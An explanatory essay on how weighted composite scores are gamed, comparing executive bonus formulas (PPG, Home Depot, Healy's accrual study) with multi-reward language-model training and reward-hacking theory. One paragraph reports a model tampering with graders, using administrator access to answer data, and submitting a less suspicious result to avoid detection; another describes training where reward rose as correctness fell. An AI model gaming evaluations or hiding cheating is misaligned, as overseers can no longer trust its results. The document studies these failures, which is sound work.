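# Composite performance formulas and how they are gamed, from executive pay to AI training

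## What is a composite performance formula, and when is it being gamed?

A composite performance formula combines several measures into one score, usually as a weighted sum. Company boards have used such formulas for decades to set executive bonuses. More recently, AI developers have begun to train language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, on similar scores. In both settings, the designer wants something that is hard to observe, such as a healthy company or a well-reasoned answer, and instead measures a few quantities that usually accompany it. The formula can be gamed when an executive or a model can raise the score without improving what the designer wanted.

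Albuquerque, Carter and colleagues (2024), in *Complexity of CEO Compensation Packages*, counted the kinds of pay, measures, time periods and benchmarks in executive pay contracts at 1,307 firms. The count doubled between 2006 and 2019. Financial measures still dominate annual bonuses. In plans that also use nonfinancial measures, the financial ones typically carry 70% to 75% of the weight, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *What Companies Reward*, which covers American company filings from 2023 to 2025.

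### One bonus and one reward

PPG, an American maker of paints and coatings, explained its 2025 bonus formula in its proxy statement, the document a listed company sends shareholders before their annual vote (PPG, 2026). The formula combines three quantities, or *measures*: adjusted earnings per share, cash flow from operations, and organic sales growth, which excludes the effects of currencies, acquisitions and disposals. A measure's *weight* is the amount that one unit of it adds to the score. Each measure also has a *threshold*, the level below which the formula pays nothing for it, and a *cap*, the level above which it pays nothing more.

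| Measure | Weight | Threshold | Target | Cap | 2025 result | Payout on the measure | Points added to the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusted earnings per share | 50% | $5.92 | $7.90 | $8.69 | $7.45 | 77% | 38.5 |
| Operating cash flow | 20% | $1,310m | $1,746m | $1,921m | $2,047m | 220% | 44.0 |
| Organic sales growth | 30% | 0.8% | 3.3% | 5.3% | 2.0% | 48% | 14.4 |

The points add up to 96.9, which PPG rounded to 97% of target. The company missed two of its three targets, but this part of the bonus still paid out almost in full because of cash flow, which contributed the most points despite having the smallest weight. If cash flow had only met its target, the total would have been 73%. The last $126 million of cash flow was above the cap and added no points.

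How much a unit of each measure adds to the score depends on the payout curve as well as the stated weight. PPG's published payouts fit a straight line from zero at the threshold to 100% at the target, so one more cent of earnings per share in that range would have added about a quarter of a point to the score. Above the target, the payout rises from 100% to 220% over a much shorter range, so the same cent adds three times as much if the line is straight there too.

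PPG's formula also paid nothing if adjusted earnings fell short of $5.92 a share, regardless of cash flow and sales. This is a form of *gating*, which means giving credit for an auxiliary measure only when the primary one is satisfied. To calculate adjusted earnings, the board's pay committee started with the $6.92 a share that PPG reported under standard accounting rules, added back items such as amortization and restructuring costs, and subtracted half of a currency gain, which brought the figure to $7.45. The three-measure formula determined half of the chief executive's annual award, and business-unit results and a personal assessment determined the rest. The total award was 93% of target.

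Lopsided results like this also occur outside the paint industry. Pfizer's *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026) describes a bonus formula that weights revenue at 40%, adjusted net income at 40% and operating cash flow at 20%. In 2025, revenue missed its target, while the other two measures exceeded their maximums. The board's committee, which also considers progress on new drugs and other qualitative factors, funded the bonus pool at 150% of target.

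Now the language model. Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, trained models on mathematics problems with three measures: whether the final answer is correct, whether the response follows the required format, and whether it keeps to a length budget. Each measure runs from 0 to 1. The score, which the field calls the *reward*, is

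$$R = w_{\text{acc}}\,r_{\text{acc}} + w_{\text{fmt}}\,r_{\text{fmt}} + w_{\text{len}}\,r_{\text{len}}$$

and in the simplest version every weight is 1. Correctness is the primary reward, the one for the main task. Format and length are auxiliary rewards, which the designer adds for secondary properties.

A neatly formatted, short response with the wrong answer earns 0 + 1 + 1 = 2. A response that reaches the right answer but ignores the format and runs far over the length budget earns 1 + 0 + 0 = 1. The wrong answer scores higher because this formula has no gate to make the format and length points depend on the answer being right.

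The reward shapes the model through reinforcement learning. The *policy* is the model being trained, seen as a rule that gives each possible response a probability. Training software samples responses from the policy, scores them, and adjusts the model so that high-scoring responses become more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. It repeats this cycle many times. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) sorts the scores by source: a separate model trained on people's preferences, a fixed rule such as a check against the known answer, or a *judge*, which is a language model that evaluates the response. The score is usually a single number given at the end of the response.

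Yuan and colleagues mostly used GRPO, or Group Relative Policy Optimization, a training method that scores each response against others sampled for the same prompt. It subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the group's standard deviation:

$$\hat{A}_j = \frac{R_j - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R) + \epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. They sampled eight responses per prompt; four are enough to see the effect. Suppose two are wrong, tidy and short (2 points each), one is right but untidy and long (1 point), and one is wrong, untidy and short (1 point). The average is 1.5 and the standard deviation 0.5, so the four responses get +1, +1, −1 and −1. The update makes the tidy wrong answers more likely, and it pushes the only correct answer down exactly as hard as the worthless one.

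Some rewards add up many more than three measures in the same way. A *rubric*, for example, is a list of weighted criteria for a response, each marked as met or not met, usually by a judge.

### What counts as gaming

The *true objective* is what the designer wants, as opposed to what the formula scores. PPG's stated objective is long-term value for shareholders, which its pay measures should go along with. *Specification gaming*, also called reward hacking in AI papers, means raising the score in a way that does not serve the score's purpose. An odd-looking score does not prove gaming. PPG's operating cash flow rose by $500 million in 2025 after the finance chief put significant effort into improving it, and a board may well want that.

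In companies, managers do much of the gaming through *accruals*, the difference between reported earnings and cash flow, which depend partly on their accounting judgments. A firm that ships goods in December and expects payment in February records the sale in December and has to estimate how many of those customers will never pay. A more optimistic estimate raises this year's earnings per share without bringing in any cash, and when customers fail to pay, the loss reduces a later year's earnings.

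Models can game a score more crudely. In April 2026 Anthropic published a system card, the safety report that accompanies a new model, for Claude Mythos Preview. *Reward Hacking*, a set of online notes on that document, lists several incidents from tests of dangerous capabilities. In two cases the model tampered with the scoring system to make it always return perfect scores. In two others it used unfair methods, such as administrator access to the data that held the correct answers, after reasoning about whether doing so was ethical. In another it had plainly cheated to get a near-perfect result, and it submitted a less suspicious one instead, reasoning explicitly about avoiding detection.

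These few cases come from tests, not training, and none depended on a weighted sum. They still show a limit of weighted sums, because a model that can rewrite the grader can do so for every measure at once, and a second measure from the same grader would not have caught the tampering. In a later post about cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic wrote that reducing reward hacking in reinforcement learning "becomes harder as models advance".

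### Do extra measures check each other?

Boards tend to think that combining several measures makes a formula harder to game. Home Depot's *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026) lists a "reasonable mix of performance measures" among the reasons its pay plans do not encourage undue risk, along with caps on payouts and payout curves without steep "cliffs" at the thresholds. The reasoning is that gaming one measure lowers the score on another. For example, a store chain can raise sales with deep discounts, which reduce operating profit, or avoid lost sales by keeping its shelves full, which slows inventory turnover. Home Depot's formula gives sales a weight of 50%, operating profit 30%, and inventory turnover 10%, with the last 10% based on a goal for sales to professional customers.

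The board's choice of weights determines how much profit executives can give up for extra sales before their bonus falls. In 2025 Home Depot's sales and profit both ended slightly below target. In that range, each 1% of the target is worth five points of payout on the measure, which adds 2.5 points to the bonus for sales and 1.5 for profit. Discounts that add 1% to sales, or $1.64 billion, raise the bonus unless they reduce operating profit by more than about $356 million. A year earlier the two measures had equal weights of 40%, and with the same targets the break-even loss would have been about $214 million. Home Depot moved weight towards sales because it saw sales as a driver of shareholder value. It may be right, but the change also weakened the profit measure's check on discounting.

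The rival claim is that each new measure gives managers something else to game. Albuquerque and colleagues make the economic argument for this, drawing on Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom's multitask theory. When objectives conflict, managers "overemphasize easier-to-achieve measures and shy from harder ones". Boards still add measures, partly on the sound principle that a contract should include any measure that provides new information about a manager's effort. Albuquerque and colleagues also link the growth in measures to pay consultants, institutional investors, the advisers who tell investors how to vote, and companies copying their peers.

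Yuan and colleagues make the AI version of the claim, which is the more troubling of the two because it can hold even when every measure is good. Correctness, format and length are all worth having, and the shortcut appears only when they are added together. If that is right, a designer cannot prevent the shortcut by choosing better measures one at a time.

How well a composite formula resists gaming depends largely on whether a trick that raises one measure lowers another, and the number of measures is a poor guide to this. Earnings and cash flow together seem to protect against the optimistic bad-debt estimate, which raises earnings but leaves cash flow unchanged. They protect poorly against *real earnings management*, which means changing business decisions to move reported earnings, because a decision such as cutting research spending raises both measures. Format and length also protect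 poorly together, since one short, formulaic response satisfies both, and only the correctness measure counts against such a response.

### Reduction and redirection

To compare the two claims, we can measure gaming as the points of score that come with no gain in the true objective. A change to the formula *reduces* gaming if total gaming across all measures falls and the true objective improves. It *redirects* gaming if gaming of one measure falls while gaming of another rises by at least as much.

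Suppose a firm pays its managers on earnings alone, and they add ten points a year with optimistic accruals. The board introduces cash flow as a second measure. The managers stop inflating accruals and instead pay December's suppliers in January, which raises year-end cash flow and adds ten points there. An auditor who looks only at accruals would report a success, but the gaming has moved to supplier payments. If the late payments had added only four points and the business had improved, the new formula would have reduced gaming, although some of it would still have moved. If they had added four points and the business had not improved, the formula would still fail the test, because it would have changed the managers' behaviour without getting the board anything it wanted.

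The composite score cannot settle which of these has happened. Write each measure as an earned part $e_i$ plus a gamed part $g_i$:

$$S = \sum_i w_i\,(e_i + g_i)$$

Someone who reads only the total score can't tell whether a ten-point rise came from better work or from late payments. In one training run by Yuan and colleagues, the total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 within five steps while average correctness fell from 0.258 to 0.090. A real reduction in gaming can even lower the score for a while, because the gamed points disappear before earned ones replace them.

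Looking at each measure separately would have exposed that run, because correctness was one of the measures. It helps much less when a measure is itself gamed. Earnings per share can be the same whether customers will pay what they owe or the company has wrongly assumed that they will. Telling these cases apart takes evidence from outside the formula, which is easier to get in AI training than in executive pay. A researcher can test a trained model on new problems with known answers as often as necessary, and change one of the formula's weights at a time. Someone who studies executives has to estimate the gamed part of earnings from published accounts, often years later, in firms whose boards chose their formulas for their own reasons.

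## Why does a weighted sum draw effort to the cheapest measure?

An agent who knows the weights can raise the score fastest by working on whichever measure gives the most points for the least effort, which may not be the work the designer wanted. Economists set out this logic around 1990 for employees whose pay depends on several measures. Computer scientists have since derived related results for scoring rules and for the rewards used to train AI systems. These results rest on different assumptions, which affect whether a designer can fix the problem by choosing better weights.

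### Tasks that compete for attention

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) starts from a dispute about paying teachers for their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing in favour of the basic skills that standardized tests cover. The usual theory of incentives could not account for the opponents' worry because it gave each worker a single task.

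In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model a worker chooses an amount of effort $t_i$ for each task, at a personal cost $C(t)$. The efforts bring the employer a benefit $B(t)$, which may be impossible to observe. They also produce measures $x_i$, each equal to the effort on that task plus random noise. Pay is a fixed sum plus a weighted sum of the measures:

$$\text{pay} = \beta + \sum_i \alpha_i x_i$$

The worker dislikes risk, to a degree $r$, and wants extra pay if his pay depends on luck. The best weights $\alpha_i$ maximize the employer's benefit minus the worker's effort cost and the cost of that risk, given that the worker will choose the efforts that suit him best.

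If effort on one task has no effect on the cost of effort on another, and the noise in each measure is independent, the employer can set each weight separately:

$$\alpha_i = \frac{B_i}{1 + r\,C_{ii}\,\sigma_i^2}$$

Here $B_i$ is the value of one more unit of effort on the task, $C_{ii}$ is the rate at which further effort gets more costly, and $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance of the noise. A noisier measure gets a lower weight.

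The teachers' case is different because the tasks compete. Tests measure basic skills (task 1), but nobody can measure higher-order thinking (task 2). Let $C_{12}$ be the amount by which effort on one task raises the cost of further effort on the other. The best weight on test scores becomes

$$\alpha_1 = \frac{B_1 - B_2\,C_{12}/C_{22}}{1 + r\,\sigma_1^2\,(C_{11} - C_{12}^2/C_{22})}$$

The term subtracted in the numerator is the value lost when effort leaves the unmeasured task. If we ignore risk ($r = 0$), value an extra unit of effort on either task at 1, and set $C_{11}$ and $C_{22}$ to 1, the best weight is $1 - C_{12}$. It is 1 if the tasks do not compete and 0.5 if they compete moderately, and it approaches zero as they become perfect substitutes. If higher-order thinking is worth twice as much as basic skills and $C_{12}$ is 0.6, the best weight is −0.2, so the school should pay teachers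 slightly less for higher scores. If the two kinds of teaching make each other easier, $C_{12}$ is negative and the best weight is above 1.

Most of Holmstrom and Milgrom's results concern the extreme case, in which the burden on the worker depends only on total effort. An extra hour is then equally burdensome on any task, so the worker spends all their time on the one that pays most. To keep two tasks going, the employer has to reward them equally. If one can't be measured, it earns no reward, so the measurable one should earn none either.

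Holmstrom and Milgrom's main example is a homeowner who hires a contractor. The homeowner can measure whether the job finishes on time, but not courtesy or attention to detail, and a job done with no care is worthless. They assume that people will do a certain amount of work without any incentive. Under a fixed fee, the contractor does that much and does not mind how it is divided between tasks, so the homeowner can ask for both care and speed. Any bonus for punctuality moves all the effort to speed and makes the job worthless. A negative bonus, which lowers the contractor's pay for finishing on time, makes the contractor neglect the schedule, which is also worse than the fixed fee. The best contract therefore has no bonus, even if the contractor is indifferent to risk.

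This conclusion depends on strong assumptions. If careless work were worth less but still worth something, a modest bonus for speed could pay for itself. Holmstrom and Milgrom also give a simpler reason why such bonuses are rare in home remodelling, which is that owners often change the design midway, and that would void the bonus clause. Their evidence from fast food is more persuasive. Franchisees, who own the long-term value of their restaurants, kept at least 90% of sales after royalties, while managers of nearly identical company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit incentive on sales or profit. This fits the theory that strong pay for current sales is safe only when the same person also bears the cost of neglecting the asset.

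In the theory, an employer has two other ways to protect a task that is hard to measure. The employer can weaken the rewards for whatever competes with it, or split the work so that one person does the easily measured tasks under strong incentives and another does the rest for a salary. A chief executive's job is hard to split this way.

### Correlation with value is not enough

Even a worker with a single task can misdirect effort if that effort affects the measure and the objective differently. Baker's *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement* (1992) showed that contracts based on something other than the employer's objective generally fail to produce the best possible effort, even when the worker does not mind risk. The size of the resulting loss depends on how the measure relates to the objective.

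For instance, suppose that a unit of a salesperson's effort is worth $2 on half of all days and nothing on the rest, and that he can tell the days apart. The measure credits every unit with $1, which is right on average. If an effort of $e$ costs him $e^2/2$ and he is paid the full measured amount, he puts in one unit every day. The average daily gain is $1 of value minus 50 cents of effort cost. Ideally, he would put in two units on good days and none on bad ones, for an average gain of $1. No weight on this measure can yield more than 50 cents, because changing the weight changes his effort equally on good and bad days.

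Automatic metrics for text have a similar weakness. *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics* (2026) distinguishes *statistical alignment*, where scores on ordinary responses correlate with human ratings, from *strategic alignment*, where the score falls when someone removes relevant information from a text and does not rise when someone manipulates the text without adding relevant information. A designer who chooses measures by their correlation with quality has checked only statistical alignment.

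The classic advice on weights has the same limitation. In *Sensitivity, Precision, and Linear Aggregation of Signals for Performance Evaluation*, Rajiv Banker and Srikant Datar (1989) worked out how to combine several noisy measures of a worker's effort. If the measures are independent, each one's weight should be proportional to its sensitivity (how far it moves when effort rises by one unit) times its precision (one divided by its variance). A measure that moves by 1 point with a variance of 1 should get twice the weight of a measure that moves by 2 points with a variance of 4.

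Banker and Datar's rule assumes there is only one kind of effort. If the worker can also game the measures, one that responds easily to gaming will look sensitive to effort. A manager who moves profit between years to smooth earnings will also make them look precise. A board that estimated sensitivity and precision from past results could therefore give the most heavily gamed measure more weight.

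### When gaming gets harder the more of it there is

Holmstrom and Milgrom noted briefly that gaming can take the place of noise in their model. If it wastes resources, the best weight balances the waste against the honest work that the weight brings about. A small example shows how this works with two measures. The agent can raise each measure by real effort $e$ or by gaming $g$, and receives

$$w_1(e_1 + g_1) + w_2(e_2 + g_2)$$

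at a personal cost of

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(e_1^2 + e_2^2 + k_1 g_1^2 + k_2 g_2^2\right)$$

A high $k$ means the measure is hard to game. The agent increases each activity until one more unit would cost as much as it pays. For real effort, the next unit costs $e$ and pays $w$, so $e = w$. For gaming, the next unit costs $kg$ and pays $w$, so $g = w/k$.

Suppose the first measure has $k_1 = 2$ and the designer moves half of the weight to a second measure:

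| Weights | Second measure | Gaming of measure 1 | Gaming of measure 2 | Total gaming | Total real effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | not used | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | hard to game ($k_2 = 4$) | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.375 | 1 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | easy to game ($k_2 = 0.5$) | 0.25 | 1 | 1.25 | 1 |

Gaming of the first measure halves in both cases, but total gaming more than doubles when the second measure is easy to game. As long as the weights add up to 1, total gaming falls only if the second measure is harder to game than the first.

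The same holds for gaming as a share of the score, which is a fairer comparison because splitting the weight also lowers the score. Gaming accounts for a third of the score with the single measure, 27% with the hard second measure and 56% with the easy one.

A designer who cared only about reducing gaming would put all the weight on the measure that is hardest to game. This would cut total gaming to 0.25 when $k_2$ is 4, but it would also end real effort on the first task. If the designer values both kinds of real effort equally, at 1 per unit, and has to compensate the agent for all costs, the best weight on each measure is $k/(k+1)$. That gives 0.8 for $k = 4$, two thirds for $k = 2$ and one third for $k = 0.5$. An easily gamed measure should therefore get some weight if it is the only way to encourage work that the designer wants.

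This example makes two assumptions that favor the designer. The first bit of real effort is almost no burden to the agent, so the agent always does some. Gaming one measure also takes no time away from anything else the agent needs to do.

### When the hours are fixed

Now give the agent a fixed number of hours. An hour of honest work adds 1 point to the first measure. An hour of gaming adds 1.5 points to it, and an hour spent gaming the second measure adds 4 points there. Honest work does nothing for the second measure. With weights that add up to 1, an hour adds the following to the score:

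| Weight on measure 2 | Honest work | Gaming measure 1 | Gaming measure 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | **1.50** | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.80 | **1.20** | 0.80 |
| 0.3 | 0.70 | 1.05 | **1.20** |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.75 | **2.00** |

The agent puts every hour into the activity in bold. It switches activities when the second weight reaches 0.273, where 1.5 times the first weight equals 4 times the second. Raising the second weight from 0.2 to 0.3 shifts all of the gaming from the first measure to the second, but the score is 1.2 points an hour at both weights.

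No choice of weights makes honest work earn the most points, because gaming the first measure always earns 50% more. Better measurement can change this. If closer auditing cuts the yield from gaming the first measure to 0.8 points an hour, honest work earns the most as long as the second weight stays below 0.2. The auditing is enough without the second measure, which only adds a new temptation if its weight is too high.

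Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, found the general test for whether any weights will induce an agent to do the work the designer wants. No weights will if the agent could match the effect of an hour of that work on every measure by spending less than an hour on something else. Otherwise, some weights will.

In their example, a student's grade combines a test and homework. An hour of studying adds 2 units to each, while an hour of cheating adds 3 to the test and an hour of copying adds 3 to the homework. Cheating is the fastest way to raise the test mark, so the student would cheat if the teacher graded only the test. But matching the effect of an hour of studying on both marks takes 80 minutes, 40 of cheating and 40 of copying, so some weights make studying the fastest way to raise the combined grade. If grades rise in direct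 proportion to effort, any weight on the test between one third and two thirds does this. If cheating and copying each added 5 units an hour, matching an hour of studying would take only 48 minutes, and no weights would work.

Studying is the best choice here because it raises both measures. In the previous example, honest work is never the best choice because it raises only the first measure, and 40 minutes of gaming can match an hour of it. Suppose we replace the second measure with one that honest work raises by 2 points an hour and gaming raises by 4. Matching an honest hour on both measures now takes 70 minutes of gaming, 40 on the first and 30 on the second. Any second weight between 0.2 and one third then gives honest work the highest weighted sum per hour, even though gaming is still the quicker way to raise each measure.

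So there is a good case for adding a measure that honest work raises along with the existing ones. Kleinberg and Raghavan suggest that a restaurant-review platform could rank restaurants by both ratings and visits. A restaurant can pay for fake reviews or fake visits, but better food raises both ratings and visits. However, gaming can also raise more than one measure at once, as it did with format and length in the mathematics training described earlier.

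Kleinberg and Raghavan also proved that a weighted sum can induce any pattern of effort that another rule rewarding higher measures can induce. If no choice of weights produces the effort a designer wants, a more elaborate formula of this kind won't either. The proof covers rules under which raising a measure never lowers the score and the agent can always gain by raising some measure further, so it excludes formulas whose reward stops rising at a cap.

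In the model, the designer knows exactly how much each activity raises each measure, the agent finds the best response, and no activity lowers a measure. The last assumption excludes the tradeoff Home Depot hopes for, in which discounts raise sales but hurt profit, so the test may be too pessimistic about measures that conflict in this way.

*Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* (2026) reviews other researchers' extensions of the model. When one rule has to serve many agents whose effort affects the measures differently, nonlinear rules can do better than weighted sums. If real improvements last into later rounds while the effects of gaming do not, the designer can induce more kinds of good behaviour than in a single round.

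### Weights for features that people can distort

Unlike employers, lenders want a credit score to predict who will repay, and need not care whether it makes anyone more reliable. In *Scoring Strategic Agents*, Ball (2019) studied how to weight the features in such a score when people can distort them. For example, a borrower can spread spending over several cards to look less indebted without becoming less likely to default.

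In Ball's model, each person distorts a feature by its weight times their ability to distort it, which is the same rule as $g = w/k$ above. If everyone is equally able to game a feature, the gaming doesn't harm prediction, because the lender can subtract the same amount from everyone. Gaming harms prediction when ability differs, because the lender cannot tell a reliable borrower who games little from a less reliable one who games a lot.

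A one-feature example shows how much this can matter. Let the undistorted feature equal the borrower's quality, with a variance of 1, and let the ability to distort it vary independently with a variance of 4. If the lender gives the feature a weight of $b$ and corrects for average gaming, the mean squared error of the prediction is

$$(1-b)^2 + 4b^4$$

A weight of 1 would be right without gaming, but with gaming it gives an error of 4, which is worse than the error of 1 from ignoring the feature. The best weight is then about 0.42, with an error of 0.46.

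The lender may find it hard to keep to a weight of 0.42, because people game the feature less at that weight, which makes it more informative and tempts the lender to rely on it more. Without a commitment, the weight settles at 0.5 and the error at 0.50. In Ball's main setting, a separate scoring company, such as the one behind FICO credit scores, helps by combining several features into one number. It gives some features less weight than seems warranted, to discourage distortion, and others more, so that the score stays right on average. The lender sees only the total and cannot undo these adjustments.

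Ball's rule reduces a feature's weight more when people differ more in their ability to game it, and when the undistorted feature is more informative about quality. These results hold for linear rules and assume that the ability to distort is unrelated to quality. If the best borrowers were also the best at gaming, distortion would itself carry information about quality. Ball cites some field evidence for the general approach, an experiment by Björkegren and colleagues (2023) in which a rule that accounted for manipulation outperformed one trained without considering it.

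### How rarely a proxy is safe to optimize

So far the agent has chosen from a short list of activities. A model in training can vary its behaviour in far more ways. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when a designer can be sure that raising a *proxy*, the reward that the training uses, will never lower the true one. They call two reward functions *hackable* if there are two policies that they rank in opposite orders. With $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ for the average total reward that policy $\pi$ earns under each function, the pair is hackable if some $\pi$ and $\pi'$ satisfy

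$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which the owner values equally. A reward that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable relative to the owner's values. The robot can miss an improvement by ignoring the kitchen, but a worse result never scores higher than a better one. A reward that counts only the attic is hackable, because cleaning only the attic scores higher than cleaning both other rooms.

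The safe case depends on the robot either cleaning a room or leaving it alone. If the robot can also take a one-half chance of cleaning the attic, the expected reward under the formula that ignores the kitchen is higher for that chance than for a clean kitchen, although a clean kitchen is worth twice as much to the owner.

Their main theorem shows more generally that if the agent can adjust its probabilities by small amounts in every direction, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if the two rank all policies identically or one of them is constant. A policy's value is itself a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation, with the rewards as weights. Unless one of these exceptions applies, the two sums increase fastest in different directions, so some small change to the policy raises one and lowers the other. Considering only policies that already score well on the proxy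 does not prevent this, since small changes in every direction are still possible among them.

This standard is very demanding for a composite formula. Suppose the true objective values two measures equally, but the formula weights them at 1 and 0.9. Giving up 1 point on the second measure to gain 0.95 on the first raises the score by 0.05 and lowers the true value by 0.05. If the agent can trade the measures off freely, the formula is safe only when its weights are exactly proportional to those in the true objective.

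When the list of policies is finite, useful unhackable pairs always exist, apart from a minor exception that *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) identified. A language model samples its responses from a probability distribution, so it is closer to the robot that can clean an attic half of the time. Whether it also has anything like the effort costs in the economic models is a separate question.

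The definition does not distinguish a tiny loss from a disaster, or a policy that training would easily find from one it would never find. Skalse and colleagues call it "arguably too strict" and stress that a hackable reward need not lead to hacking. They cite experiments by Pan and colleagues (2022), who built flawed rewards for nine settings and saw hacking in five. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) still treats the definition as canonical, while *Correlated Proxies* (2024) rejects it as too restrictive.

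A yes-or-no definition also hides how much an added measure can help. Suppose the true objective values two measures equally, and small changes in behaviour are equally likely in every direction. If a formula scores only the first measure, the score and the true objective move in opposite directions for about a quarter of these changes. Adding the second measure at half the weight of the first reduces that to about a tenth, though both formulas are hackable. How much this helps depends on how easily the agent can find the remaining changes that raise the score but lower the true objective, since training moves towards whatever raises the score.

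## How do executives shift and smooth earnings around a bonus formula?

Under a bonus formula with a threshold and a cap, extra earnings raise the bonus in some years and not in others. An executive can therefore collect more in bonuses by moving earnings from years when they would not raise the bonus to years when they would, even though the company earns no more in total. Accruals make this possible because they reverse in later years.

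Healy (1984), in *The Effect of Bonus Schemes on Accounting Decisions*, argued that the same bonus plan can tempt managers to report either higher or lower earnings. He worked out which direction would benefit an executive in a given year and tested his predictions on large American companies. Earlier researchers had assumed that bonus plans always tempt managers to report higher earnings, and their results conflicted. In 1980, 90% of the 1,000 largest US manufacturers paid bonuses based on accounting earnings. Standard Oil of California, for example, could set aside for bonuses 2% of the amount by which its income exceeded 6% of its capital.

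### Healy's model

In the model, a single manager receives the bonus

$$B = p \cdot \min\{U',\ \max\{E - L,\ 0\}\}$$

where $E$ is reported earnings, $L$ is the threshold, $U'$ is the largest amount above the threshold that counts, and $p$ is the share that the manager receives. The cap on earnings is therefore $U = L + U'$.

At the end of the year, the manager sees what earnings would be with only the required accounting adjustments. He then chooses a further accrual that raises or lowers earnings by up to $K$. He might change how the company depreciates its equipment, speed up or delay deliveries near year-end, or assign more factory overheads to unsold stock, which keeps those costs out of this year's earnings. The model has two years, and whatever he adds to earnings in the first is subtracted from the second.

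Suppose the threshold is $100 million, the cap is $150 million, the manager can move $15 million, and $p$ is 2%. All amounts below are in millions of dollars.

| Earnings before the manager's choice | Accrual he chooses | Reported earnings | Bonus without the accrual | Bonus with it | Effect on next year's earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | −15 | 65 | 0 | 0 | +15 |
| 120 | +15 | 135 | 0.40 | 0.70 | −15 |
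| 140 | +10 | 150 | 0.80 | 1.00 | −10 |
| 158 | −8 | 150 | 1.00 | 1.00 | +8 |
| 170 | −15 | 155 | 1.00 | 1.00 | +15 |

When earnings are 80, the most he can report is 95, which still earns no bonus. Reporting even less costs him no bonus that year, so he shifts 15 of earnings into the next year by writing assets off early or deferring revenue. Accountants call this *taking a bath*.

Suppose an executive's bonus stops growing once earnings reach 150, and he can shift up to 15 of earnings between this year and next. If earnings are 120 before any shifting, each extra dollar raises his bonus, so he adds the full 15. This lowers next year's earnings by the same amount, but he prefers a certain bonus now to an uncertain one later. At 140 he adds only 10, which brings earnings to the cap. At 158 the last 8 would add nothing to his bonus, so he defers them to next year. At 170 he defers the full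 15, which still leaves earnings 5 above the cap.

When earnings before accruals are between 85 and 115, the manager can choose whether to get a bonus this year, and his choice depends on what he expects next year. Suppose he expects 120 before accruals next year and values next year's bonus at 90% of the same bonus today. He then takes the bath below 112 and the push above it, so he reports 96 if he has 111 and 128 if he has 113. If he expects only 80 next year, saved earnings wouldn't get him a bonus then, so he takes the bonus now whenever earnings before accruals are above 85.

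### The test on 94 companies

Healy collected the bonus plans of 94 of the 250 largest American industrial companies and applied each plan's own definitions of earnings, threshold and cap. The data cover 1,527 company-years between 1930 and 1980. Thirty of the companies had both a threshold and a cap. Another 123 companies paid bonuses but did not publish enough detail for him to use.

Outsiders cannot see which accruals a manager chose and which the rules required, so Healy measured total accruals. He sorted the company-years into three groups:

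- a low group, where reported earnings fell below the threshold
- an upper group, where cash flow from operations exceeded the cap
- a middle group, with all the rest.

If the model is right, accruals should be lower in the low and upper groups than in the middle one.

For plans with both a threshold and a cap, accruals were negative more often in the low and upper groups than in the middle group, and lower on average. All of these results were significant at the 0.5% level. For plans without a cap, the evidence was mixed. Average accruals were −3.7% of total assets in the low group and −1.6% in the middle group, a difference significant at the 1% level. But accruals were negative in 62% of the low years and 64% of the middle years, a slight difference in the opposite direction from the one predicted. A few very large write-downs could produce this pattern even if companies did not generally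 push earnings down further in low years, and the low group had only 74 company-years, against 1,006 in the middle.

Inventory and unpaid customer bills followed the bonus incentives most closely. The inventory part of accruals was positive in 80% of the middle years but in only 59% of the low years and 69% of the upper years. Healy added that the tests somewhat overstate the statistical significance of the evidence for his theory, because they treat each year as independent when a company's accruals in one year resemble those in the next.

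He also looked for the same pattern in changes of accounting procedure, such as a switch from one depreciation method to another. Companies make these changes voluntarily, so they reflect choice more clearly than total accruals do. He gathered 342 changes from 1968 to 1980, 242 of which came with some information about their effect on earnings. Contrary to the prediction, when earnings were below the threshold or above the cap, managers did not favour procedures that lowered them.

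Healy suggested that changing an accounting procedure is a clumsy way to move earnings between years. A company that switches its depreciation method rarely switches back the next year, but it can speed up or delay sales every December. Companies also disclosed the effect of a change only for its first year, so he could not tell how it affected later bonuses. A different test did link procedure changes to bonus plans. In nine of twelve years, companies that had just adopted or changed a bonus plan made more voluntary accounting changes than the others. The test doesn't show whether managers wanted to raise or lower earnings.

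### Bias below the threshold

Healy conceded a more serious problem with the result for the low group. He put a company-year in that group if its *reported* earnings were below the threshold, and reported earnings already include accruals.

Consider two companies that each have a cash flow of 105 and a bonus threshold of 100. One has ordinary accruals of −10, so it reports 95 and falls in the low group. The other has ordinary accruals of +10, so it reports 115 and falls in the middle group. The low group now has negative accruals and the middle group has positive ones, as the theory predicts, even though neither company manipulated its earnings.

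The upper group has a related weakness. If demand is unexpectedly strong, a company sells down its inventory, which raises cash flow and lowers the inventory part of accruals. The company is then more likely to land in the upper group, where its low accruals look like an attempt to save earnings for next year.

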